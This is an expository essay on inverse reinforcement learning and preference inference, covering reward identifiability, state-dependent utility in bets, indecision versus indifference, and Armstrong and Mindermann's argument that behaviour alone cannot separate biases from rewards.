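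The observer can also be part of the environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, studied a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as rangers who patrol a reserve and a poacher who decides whether to enter. Suppose the rangers patrol on half of all days. One poacher gains 2 by entering on a day without a patrol and loses 2 if caught, while another gains or loses 10. Entering gains each of them zero on average, so with softmax choice and σ = 1 both enter half the time, and the rangers can't tell them apart however long they watch. If the rangers patrol on 60% of days instead, the first poacher enters 40% of the time and the second 12%.

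Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no fixed policy, however long the leader keeps to it, yields enough information to guarantee a nearly optimal policy later. Their algorithm instead varies the leader's policy to get informative responses. The leader's remaining loss shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it, and no method could improve much on that rate. The leader may never learn the follower's exact reward, but will know enough to choose well. They assume that the leader knows which features the reward depends on, and that the follower responds by softmax to the current policy alone. A poacher who realised that the patrols were experiments might break the second assumption by staying away for a month to mislead the rangers.

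### People who look further ahead

As the last section showed, a reward that fits the gym member at β = 0.9 can predict the wrong behaviour at β = 0.5. An observer can use this by watching two people with the same reward but different discount factors. By Rolland and colleagues' test, watching two such members use the same home and gym would identify the reward up to a constant. This requires the available actions to differ enough in where they lead.

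However, the observer must know both discount factors, which people do not announce. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied the case where the observer must infer them too. Their motivating example is intensive care, where some doctors take patients off ventilators sooner than others. In the gym example, two members supply four probabilities, but there are now five unknowns (three rewards and two discount factors), so at least one stays undetermined. Each further member adds two probabilities but only one unknown, their discount factor.

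Yao and colleagues tried many pairs of discount factors in a small test problem with two experts, and for each pair exactly one reward fitted, up to a constant. An observer who guessed the discount factors wrong would still get a unique answer, with no warning that it was wrong. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted in all three problems they studied, at least to the nearest hundredth.

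That is encouraging, but the simulated experts shared a reward because Yao and colleagues gave them one. Two real doctors who treat the same patient differently may well disagree about how to weigh discomfort against risk. If so, a method that assumes a common reward will wrongly attribute their different choices to differences in patience.

### Assumptions that stand in for new environments

A deadline can sometimes serve the same purpose as a second environment. Suppose the gym member has two steps left and nothing afterwards matters to her. On the last step, only the immediate reward counts, so her choice at home shows directly whether she likes setting off. On the step before, she also considers where she will be next. Cao and colleagues prove that comparing behaviour at different distances from a known end can identify the reward up to a constant, and in this example two steps are enough.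 The observer has to know what the end is worth to her, and her reward must be the same on both steps.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that rewards stay constant. If the reward can change at every step, the ambiguity returns, so they assumed that it changes rarely. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extending each stretch of time for as long as a single reward can explain it and starting a new stretch when none can. They prove that this finds an explanation with the fewest changes. But several explanations may tie, and the person's wants may have changed more often.

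Assumptions like this are called sparsity assumptions because they favor rewards with few components. Another version favors rewards that are zero almost everywhere. It would give the right answer for the gym member, whose true reward has one non-zero entry while the shaped reward has two. But it would wrongly assign the same one-entry reward to a woman who really did love setting off for the gym and hate leaving it, since she would behave identically.

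Knowing what the reward depends on narrows the possibilities further. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm whose productivity changes regardless of what the firm does, so no set of environments could identify an unrestricted reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and investment, two environments were enough to identify the weights exactly, because this assumption ruled out any bonus that depended on productivity alone.

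Economists more often rely on an anchor action, and sometimes they have good grounds for the reward they give it. Kang mentions a well-known study of when a bus company replaces its engines, in which the anchor is replacement and its reward comes from the cost of a new engine. There is no comparable price for a person's enjoyment. In the last section, wrongly giving staying put a reward of zero led to the shaped reward, which fits the gym member's old behaviour perfectly but fails once the road changes.

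| After the roadworks (σ = 1) | Prediction from the wrong anchor | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Sets off from home | More than 99.9% of the time | 50% |
| Leaves the gym | More than 99.9% of the time | 2% |

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) criticises economists for reporting that a quantity is "identified under normalization" as if the data had identified it, when a different normalisation might have given a different answer. Even adding a constant to every reward can change the answer. For a perfectly rational member, moving from home to the gym raises her value from 9 to 10, or 11%. If 1 is added to every reward, the same move raises it from 19 to 20, or 5%. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that some predictions are the same under every normalisation, but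 this has to be checked for each one.

### When the person changes with the environment

All the results about several environments assume that the person stays the same while the environment changes. In practice, a change of environment often changes the person too. Suppose the gym member doesn't mind a journey that gets her to the gym but finds driving in a circle irritating, so setting off from home has a reward of −1 during the roadworks. An observer who assumes that her reward is the same in both environments will find exactly one reward, up to a constant, that fits everything she does.

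| State and action | Reward before roadworks | Reward during roadworks | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home, switch | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Gym, stay | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Gym, switch | 0 | 0 | 1.11 |

The inferred reward matches both of her policies perfectly but is wrong in both environments. It implies that she enjoys leaving the gym as much as staying there. The spare equation can expose a false assumption, but it doesn't here because a change confined to the reward for leaving home happens to satisfy it. A third environment might reveal the error. If journeys from the gym also circled back, the inferred reward would predict that she leaves half the time, but she would actually leave 27% of the time. If her feelings about journeys changed again, though, the third environment would not help the observer.

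Useful environments may also be hard to find. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and Rawat and Rust note that the rate has varied too little for economists to infer the effect of a lower tax from past data. They had to estimate preferences under the high tax and simulate how people would respond to a lower one. A government could at least change the tax, but nobody can have a person live through two careers, or raise children and then not raise them, to learn which she prefers. She would have changed by the second attempt anyway.

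Beliefs can also change, or fail to change when they should. Suppose nobody tells the gym member about the roadworks, and for a while she keeps acting as if the road led to the gym. Her policy is then the same in both environments. An observer who assumes she knows about the roadworks will again find a reward that is unique up to a constant, but it will be the log-policy reward, under which she sets off only because she likes setting off. She is actually trying to get to the gym and is mistaken about the road.

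## Can choices separate wants from beliefs and indecision?

An observer has to infer both what the gym member wants and what she believes from the same actions. Otherwise, the observer could mistake her false belief about the road for a love of setting off. The difficulty is easiest to see in bets, which involve a single decision and no planning.

### A bet on an operation

Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances before she agrees. A decision theorist offers to find out by seeing which bets he accepts. The economist Robert Aumann put a version of this case to the statistician Leonard Savage. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) uses it to show how the method can fail.

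Suppose Mr Smith judges a bet by its expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each payoff by its probability and adding up the results. Let p be the chance he gives to success, and let k₁ and k₂ be the utility of a dollar to him if the operation succeeds and if it fails. For simplicity, assume that a hundred dollars is worth a hundred times as much to him as one. A bet that pays x dollars on success and y dollars on failure is then worth

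p k₁ x + (1 − p) k₂ y.

His choices depend only on the products p k₁ and (1 − p) k₂, and very different beliefs can give the same products.

| Mr Smith's outlook | Chance of success, failure | Utility of a dollar after success, failure | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy money less as a widower | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| Would need money more as a widower | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.25, 2.5 | 1, 0.5 |
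| Values money the same either way | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 0.5 |

With any of these outlooks, he would be as happy with $50 on success as with $100 on failure, and he would make the same choice between any two bets. Yet he could put his wife's chances at 50%, 80%, 67% or any other figure strictly between 0 and 100%, because dividing the products by the probabilities always gives utilities that fit. So even an unlimited number of bets would rule out only that he is certain of the outcome. They may not rule out even that, because a husband too grief-stricken to care about money would pay nothing for a bet on failure, just as if he thought failure impossible.

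Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, where a state is one of the ways the uncertainty might turn out. Some kinds of state dependence show up in choices. Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, and values x dollars at x if she lives but at √x if she dies. He would rather win $100 if she lives than if she dies, since 100 is more than 10, but he would rather win 25 cents if she dies, since 0.5 is more than 0.25. An observer who read each choice as a sign of which outcome he thought likelier would get contradictory answers, and would know that something was wrong. If her death simply halved or doubled the value of every dollar, his choices would not contradict each other, so the observer would have no such warning.

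### Savage's assumption

Savage's 1954 theory sets out conditions under which a person chooses as if maximising expected utility. It assigns that person a single probability for each event by assuming that a payoff has the same utility whatever happens. For Mr Smith, that probability would be 67%. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that this assumption is a convention that no choice could refute. This assumption resembles the anchor assumption in the gym example, which fitted her behaviour perfectly whether or not it was true.

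Savage replied to Aumann by describing the payoffs more fully, so that "$50 and my wife is alive" and "$50 and my wife is dead" count as different consequences. Baccelli points out that the theory would then require Mr Smith to rank impossible bets, such as one that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when it has failed. One could also defend Savage's assumption as the simplest that fits, but Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Here, the simplest hypothesis could lead Mrs Smith to infer that her husband's probability is 67% when it is 50%.

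Watching Mr Smith change his mind would not help either. Suppose a scan comes back clear, and a clear scan is twice as likely if the operation is going to succeed. If he began at 50%, he moves to 67%, and if he began at 80%, he moves to 89%. With the utilities in the table, probability times utility is now four times as large for success as for failure in both cases, so he would still make the same bets whichever belief he began with. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, proves that the same holds for any evidence, as long as the person updates by Bayes' rule.

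Any row of the table can be used to predict Mr Smith's bets, but the choice of row matters when a person can affect the outcome. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, show that an employer who relies on the probabilities and utilities from Savage's model may write an incentive contract that leads a worker to act against the employer's interests. Effort changes the probabilities but not the utilities, so the employer needs to know each separately as well as their product.

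### Influence, insurance and imaginary odds

An observer can use the same fact. The economist Jacques Drèze saw that people reveal more about their beliefs when they can influence what they are betting on, and he developed the idea in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences* (1987). One of his examples is an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target.

Suppose the archer hits 80% of the time when he tries to hit and 20% of the time when he tries to miss, and knows this about himself. A dollar is worth 1.25 to him after a hit and 2.5 after a miss. When he tries to hit, the products of probability and value are 1 for a hit and 0.5 for a miss, the same as Mr Smith's. When he tries to miss, they are 0.25 and 2. If an observer guessed that a dollar was worth 2 after a hit and 1 after a miss, the products for trying to hit would fit even odds of hitting. But the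 products for trying to miss would then require a probability of 2 for missing, which is impossible. Only the true pair of utilities makes the probabilities add up to one for both ways of shooting.

This calculation assumes that the archer cares only about money and that neither way of shooting takes more effort. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, notes that ruling out differences in effort is a major restriction. The method also assumes that the value of a dollar after a hit does not depend on which bet the archer holds. It can help Mrs Smith only if her husband performs the operation himself.

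Mr Smith's beliefs might be easier to recover if he were less sure of them. Baccelli considers a person who holds a set of probabilities and judges each bet by the worst of them. If he thinks the chance of success is between 40% and 60%, he uses 40% for a bet that pays on success and 60% for one that pays on failure. The probabilities he uses vary with the bet, as the archer's vary with how he shoots, so the same arithmetic can separate them from his utilities. This variation is missing when someone uses a single probability, as textbooks recommend. But the set recovered in this way may partly reflect the person's dislike of uncertainty as well as his beliefs.

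Karni's own proposal uses insurance and new information. Suppose a man can buy health insurance and can also diet to lower his risk of a heart attack, and a blood test suggests that the risk is high. Normally the result would make him keener to diet. If it does not, the insurance payout must exactly make up for the harm of a heart attack, so that he no longer minds whether he has one. An observer who has found the payouts that do this knows the man's utilities and can infer his probabilities from his other choices. The method requires a payout large enough to compensate for the loss, and perhaps no sum would compensate Mr Smith for losing his wife.

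Another approach is to ask people what they would choose if the odds were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) combined real preferences with preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. For example, we could ask Mr Smith to imagine that the operation had a 50% chance of success. He would swap $50 on success for $100 on failure if a dollar is worth twice as much to him when his wife lives, or $100 on success for $50 on failure if it is worth half as much. His real bets would then reveal the probability he believes. However, *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) found that the 1983 system does not guarantee a unique probability, although a different system, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, does.

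Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way. Nobody can observe Mr Smith choosing under odds he does not believe, so the decision theorist has to rely on what he says he would do.

### Beliefs about what leads to what

Decisions that unfold over time involve many more beliefs. With two states and two actions, the example of the ageing car had nine unknowns and only two observable probabilities. With ten states and three actions, there are 20 observable probabilities and 301 unknowns. Of those unknowns, 30 are rewards, one is the discount factor, and the other 270 are beliefs, in the form of independent probabilities describing what the person thinks each action will lead to.

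Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from data and use them as people's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It is reasonable for a commuter who has driven the same road hundreds of times, but much less so for someone choosing a career or an operation, who may make that choice only once.

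Sometimes an observer knows the reward instead and can solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of a tennis server, who presumably wants to win the game. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues studied top professionals, who can serve to the receiver's left, right or body, in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024). They estimated how often a serve in each direction landed in and won the point, depending on the score and on where the player had served before. They then looked for the beliefs about these chances that would best explain the player's serves as sensible choices.

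The beliefs that Anderson and colleagues recovered were often wrong. If Rafael Nadal was trying to win the whole game when he served to Roger Federer, his serves implied that he expected to win about 64% of such games, but he won 79%. They also calculated that he could have raised his win rate against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by serving in better directions, if Djokovic did not adapt.

But these beliefs depended on how far ahead the players were thinking. If Nadal was only trying to win the current point, his serves to Federer implied a win rate of about 81%, which is close to the true rate. Models with shorter horizons fitted better for seven of the ten pairs of players, and the model in which the server plans for the whole game fitted best for only one. So even with a known reward, the observer had to make an assumption about how people plan, which is itself uncertain.

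Researchers also disagree about whether the players are mistaken. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates were remarkably close to those predicted for optimal play. Anderson and colleagues say their result differs largely because they took the direction of earlier serves into account. The reward is also slightly uncertain, since a player who wanted to spare a sore shoulder might serve the same way as one who misjudged an opponent.

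### Asking people what they expect

Researchers can instead ask people what they believe. Manski argued for this in *Measuring Expectations* (2004), saying that economists had been too quick to dismiss what people say. For instance, enrolment data alone cannot show whether someone who doesn't go to college expects a degree to add little to her salary or cares little about money. Manski proposed asking people for the percentage chance of an outcome and combining their answers with data on their choices.

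For Mr Smith this works well if he is honest. If he says 50%, the products of 1 and 0.5 imply that a dollar is worth twice as much to him if his wife lives. People often round such answers, but even if his "50%" means anything from 45% to 55%, a dollar is still worth between about 1.6 and 2.4 times as much to him if she lives. The observer therefore learns more about his beliefs from one approximate answer than from any number of bets.

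Paying Mr Smith to be accurate could make things worse. Suppose the decision theorist offers him $100 minus a penalty of $100 times the square of his error. If he says 70% and the operation succeeds, his error is 0.3 and he loses $9. This rule rewards honesty in someone who values money the same whatever the outcome. But if Mr Smith believes 50% and a dollar is worth twice as much to him when his wife lives, he does best by saying 67%. Baccelli notes that state-dependent utility is a problem for all such payment schemes, which economists call scoring rules.

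Without payment, the observer has to trust the answer. Mr Smith might exaggerate to reassure his wife, or say 50% because he has no idea. He might also act on a different belief from the one he reports, and economists turned to bets partly to avoid this. These are good reasons to check stated probabilities against other evidence, and some of those probabilities have held up well. When the US Health and Retirement Study asked older Americans for their chance of living to a given age, those who gave lower chances tended to die sooner.

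### People who have not decided

All the methods so far assume that people have settled what they want. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one near her parents and one abroad, and cannot say that either is better. She may be indifferent and regard them as equally good. Or she may be undecided because she has not worked out how to weigh living near her parents against the adventure of living abroad, in which case economists say her preferences are incomplete.

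Economists have commonly held that the preferences someone's choices reveal must be complete, since people always end up choosing something. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, disagree and show that choices can sometimes distinguish indifference from indecision. Philosophers use a test, often called the small-improvement test, that shows how. If the two jobs were equally good to her, she should prefer the one near her parents once its salary rises by $500 a year. If she would still take either, she was not indifferent before, since she certainly prefers the job near her parents with the raise to the same job without it.

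The difference matters to anyone choosing on her behalf. An assistant could safely accept whichever offer came with less paperwork if she were indifferent, but if she were undecided, the assistant would be making a decision she had not yet made.

The test requires knowing that she *would* take either job, but an ordinary choice shows only the one she took. Gerasimou's *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment that let people pick several options at once and let some of them avoid choosing at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), incomplete preferences explained behavior better than ordinary rational choice did for most of the people who departed from rational choice by putting decisions off. But people also delay because none of the options is good enough,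 or because they hope for a better one.

Even with repeated choices, noise can look like indecision. Suppose the woman's preferences are complete but she chooses by softmax with σ = 1. She values the two jobs equally, and the extra $500 adds 0.05 to the value of the one near her parents. She would then choose that job 51% of the time, so she would seem to fail the small-improvement test even though she was indifferent between the original jobs. Distinguishing her from someone who picked each job half the time would take several thousand choices, far more than anyone makes between careers.

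More data would not necessarily settle the matter, because being undecided doesn't determine how often someone picks each option. An undecided woman might take the better-paid job 51% of the time too, because she reads the salary last. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies Eliaz and Ok's method to people who choose at random because they have no strict preference. Under softmax, people choose at random even when they have a strict preference, so the observer needs a behavioural model before the method can help.

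People can be undecided about facts as well as values, which *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls indecisiveness in beliefs and in tastes. Choices can fail to separate the two because, again, they reveal only the product of an outcome's probability and the value of a dollar in that outcome. Suppose Mr Smith will swap one bet for another only when he is sure it is better, and his choices show that the product for failure is between 0.4 and 0.6 times the product for success. Either kind of indecision could lead to these bets. He may know that a dollar is worth half as much to him if his wife dies, but be unsure whether her chance of survival is nearer 45% or 56%. Or he may be sure that her chance is 50%, but not know how much he would care about money without her.

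### Is there an answer to find?

Mr Smith and the woman with two job offers both leave the observer with several possibilities, but perhaps for different reasons. He may have a belief that his choices don't reveal, while she may have no ranking to discover. Philosophers call the first situation underdetermination and the second indeterminacy, and have long argued over which applies when we interpret other people.

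Willard Van Orman Quine argued that translation is indeterminate in *Word and Object* (1960). In his example, a linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the linguist could make either fit everything the speakers would ever say by adjusting the translation of other words. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, because there is nothing more to meaning than what speakers are disposed to say and do. Donald Davidson, who had worked on experiments in decision theory, extended this approach to beliefs and desires. He compared rival interpretations to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers to record the same facts.

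David Lewis took the opposite view in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He thought the physical facts about a person, together with general principles about what makes someone a believer and a chooser, should settle what that person believes and wants. If two quite different interpretations satisfied all the principles we knew of, he would conclude we had not yet found them all.

Lewis's view seems better for Mr Smith. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales works if we care only about his bets, but 50% and 80% are not two ways of recording the same opinion about whether his wife will survive. He would give her different advice depending on which he believed, and would answer differently if asked to imagine other odds. So there is still a question of which he believes, even if we cannot answer it from his bets.

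The woman's case is less clear. Perhaps she has a preference that she would recognise after a month of thinking. Or perhaps she would choose the job near her parents after a month near them and the other job after a month abroad, and nothing about her now makes either choice the right one. Lewis's principles need not settle which job she prefers, since the correct interpretation could be that she is undecided. An observer who models her with a reward function cannot record that she is undecided. If she picks each job half the time, the softmax formula gives both the same value, and the observer will conclude that she is indifferent.

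## What follows if nobody knows how people fall short of rationality?

In every inference so far, the observer assumed a behavioural model (perfect rationality, softmax or impatience of some known form) and worked back from the policy to the reward function. Real people also procrastinate, forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge their chances, and nobody has a complete account of these failings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why an observer cannot separate these failings from the rewards using behaviour alone.

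### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is the reward function. The planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and mental limits. To keep things simple, they assume that a policy picks one action in each state, with no randomness. An observer who knows the policy π exactly can look for pairs that satisfy

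p(R) = π.

If P is the collection of planners that the observer considers possible, the identified set for the reward function is

{ R : p(R) = π for some p in P }.

When P contains every possible planner, the identified set contains every reward function. This is because P then includes the planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π for any R.

Consider a woman who pays for a gym membership but stays at home. If a friend drops her at the gym she stays and exercises, but she never sets off by herself. Her policy is therefore to stay wherever she is. All five of these pairs produce it:

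| Planner | Reward function | How to help her |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient (acts as if β were 0.1) | 1 for staying at the gym, −0.2 for setting off, 0 otherwise | Get her to the gym |
| Perfectly rational (β = 0.9) | 0.01 for staying at the gym, −0.2 for setting off, 0 otherwise | Leave her alone |
| Indifferent (stays put whatever the reward) | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to her |
| Greedy (takes the highest immediate reward) | 1 for staying, 0 for moving | Let her stay put |
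| Anti-greedy (takes the lowest immediate reward) | −1 for staying, 0 for moving | Keep her moving |

Most people would take one of the first two explanations seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate, and can build degenerate pairs for any policy. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, so she never makes a mistake. Under the anti-greedy pair, everything she does is a mistake.

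Watching the gym member in more environments would not rule these pairs out. The roadworks in an earlier section helped because the observer assumed that she planned the same way before and after them. Without that assumption, a planner can return one policy for the old road and any other policy for the new one.

### Half of the largest possible regret

An assistant that cannot rule out any reward function might still look for a safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that none exists, using a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 about agents with unreliable reward signals. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R, written Reg(π, R), is how far its total reward falls short of the best available total. For every policy π,

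max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done. If the highest possible total under any given reward function is B and the lowest is W, a policy with total T has a regret of B − T. Under the exact negative of that reward function, the policy's total is −T and the best possible total is −W, so its regret is T − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, which is the largest possible regret under either function, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

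Armstrong and Mindermann limit each reward to between −1 and 1. With β = 0.9, an assistant that decides where the woman goes could then have a regret of up to 20. The theorem guarantees that every policy, including doing nothing and the minimax regret policy, has a regret of at least 10 under some reward function. This is a worst-case result and doesn't measure how probable such a reward function is.

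### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Preferring the simplest theory fails here, although it normally helps against results like the one above.

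Suppose the shortest program for the woman's whole policy, covering every situation she could face, is a million bits long, and a simple extra instruction takes 100 bits. Any pair that fits her policy will produce it once we add the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function". The program for such a pair must therefore be at least 999,900 bits long, because otherwise adding the instruction would give a program for the policy shorter than the shortest one. The indifferent pair needs only the policy and the instruction "return this policy whatever the reward", which comes to 1,000,100 bits, so it is within 200 bits of the simplest possible pair. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are almost as short, for the same reason.

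Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its negative. For any pair that fits, we can reverse the sign of every reward and replace the planner with one that reverses the signs back before it plans. The new pair produces the same policy and takes only a little longer to describe. For the impatient woman, the reversed pair implies that she hates exercising, enjoys setting off and reliably does the opposite of what would suit her. An assistant that accepted this would send her back and forth between home and the gym without ever letting her exercise.

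Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit needed to describe an explanation halves its probability, so a reversed pair that needed ten extra bits would be about a thousand times less probable. But the reversed pair may not need any extra bits, because a planner that seeks the lowest total takes no longer to describe than one that seeks the highest, and a list of penalties is as short as a list of rewards.

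### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which the steps involved, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, take only short programs. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation we would accept, which they call the "reasonable" pair, is more complex than the degenerate ones. If the conjecture is true, simplicity favours the wrong answer. Even if it is false, the reasonable pair is only roughly as simple as the degenerate pairs, so simplicity gives no strong reason to choose it.

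The main argument for the conjecture is that people who see the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it reflect wants and which are mistakes. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same acts. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the reasonable pair must contain information that is not in the policy. This seems right, but the argument does not show how much. If there were only eight defensible standards of rationality, three bits would be enough to specify which one to use.

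Armstrong and Mindermann point out that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. They treat this as evidence, but not proof, that no such theory exists. A proof would need an exact definition of "reasonable", which for now only means "in line with human judgements about rationality". They expect that anyone who could define it exactly would already have nearly solved the problem.

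The choice of programming language also affects which pair is simplest. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair, which would make that pair the simplest, but they would already have to know which pair was reasonable. Researchers have not agreed on what makes a language fair for measuring simplicity.

Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not penalise the indifferent planner, which only has to run the policy. Requiring a simple planner or a simple reward function does not help either, because each degenerate pair has one or the other. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as modelling a woman as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

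### Considering only plausible planners

An obvious response is to leave absurd planners out of P, such as the anti-greedy planner, since nobody believes that the woman always does the opposite of what she wants. How much ambiguity this removes depends on which planners remain.

Suppose the observer knows that setting off has a reward of −0.2, and that staying at home and leaving the gym have a reward of 0. The only unknown is g, her reward for each step at the gym, which lies between −1 and 1. With β = 0.9, going to the gym and staying there is worth 9g − 0.2 to her. She stays at home, so g is at most about 0.02 if she is perfectly rational, and weaker assumptions about her rationality allow a wider range.

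| Assumption about her planner | Possible g |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0 to 0.02 |
| Her policy costs her at most 1 in total | −0.10 to 0.13 |
| Her policy costs her at most 4 in total | −0.40 to 0.47 |
| Impatient, with β anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| None | −1 to 1 |

A mild assumption can exclude a lot, but every row except the first leaves open whether she would be better off at the gym.

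If the observer is sure that she is impatient, other situations can narrow the range. Suppose she has β = 0.1 and g = 1. She will set off once the disutility of the effort is below about 0.11, or below about 0.011 if the journey takes one step longer. The second threshold is a tenth of the first, so the observer can infer β and then work out g.

Even then, the observer would not know whether her impatience is a mistake. She may care about her future health but fail to act on that concern, or she may not care about it much. She would set off at the same costs in both cases, but she would want help overcoming her impatience only in the first.

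### Learning biases along with rewards

Researchers have built programs that infer biases and rewards together. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, used a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Their program allowed for softmax noise, hyperbolic discounting, failure to foresee one's own temptation, and false beliefs about which places were open.

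In one test, a person ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoided the donut store. The program treated the donuts as a temptation and gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A version that did not allow for temptation inferred that the person preferred donuts.

Evans and colleagues could not check this against a known true preference, so they compared it with human opinion. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to show a clear majority. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations for a single trip that ended at the more distant donut store. Some mentioned temptation, some thought the person did not know that the nearer branch was open, and others thought the person liked the farther one better. Evans and colleagues wanted future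 work to find a better standard than human opinion.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing possible biases in advance. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could in principle learn any bias. The data came from 12 kinds of simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, including rational, short-sighted, hyperbolic, overconfident and underconfident people and a noisy version of each. Because the people were simulated, the researchers knew the true rewards and could measure how much of the highest possible reward someone would get by acting on the inferred rewards.

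| Method | Average share of the highest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assume softmax | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards, then infer the other rewards | 90% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from scratch | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Starting from scratch gave almost useless rewards but the best predictions. This method predicted 72% of the rational simulated people's actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the method that started from a rational planner. Accurate prediction is therefore not evidence that the inferred rewards are right. The methods that worked relied on either an assumption that people are close to rational or information about what people wanted in 7,000 of the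 8,000 demonstrations.

Neural networks in 2019 were also poor planners. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning method, the share for rational people rose from about 87% to 98%, but it fell below 9% when the same people acted with some noise. Better networks would reduce the planning errors, but they would still need a sensible starting point.

Later work found that irrationality can help the observer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards are, so their choice reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer where that reward is. This only works if the observer knows that the person is an optimist.

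*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) covers yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to treat a patient who may be ill. A doctor who treats whenever the chance of illness is above 20% considers a missed illness four times as bad as a needless treatment. An observer could not find this threshold if every case were clear-cut, so uncertain cases reveal more. The paper also contains a proof that the observer can sometimes identify the exact trade-off even when the doctor's decisions are not the best possible. This requires a weaker assumption than perfect rationality, but the observer still has to assume that the doctor is trying to balance the two kinds of mistake.

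### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Skalse doubts that anyone will ever produce an error-free behavioural model, by hand or by machine learning. Psychologists can still make their models more accurate. The key question is then whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors each standard model can tolerate. A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates none, because it has to treat every mistake as something the person wanted. With a softmax model, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly if the observer gets the amount of noise σ wrong. In the version of softmax where people choose noisily now but expect to choose perfectly later, the observer can even get the form of the noise wrong, and the inferred reward function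 will still have the right best policy as long as the person's best action in each state is also their most likely one.

Systematic biases often break this condition. If the woman with the membership would be better off at the gym but stays at home nine times out of ten, a softmax observer will conclude that she is better off at home. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

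Errors about discounting and the environment can do more damage. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means they rank all policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. If the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 in any environment where actions affect what happens.

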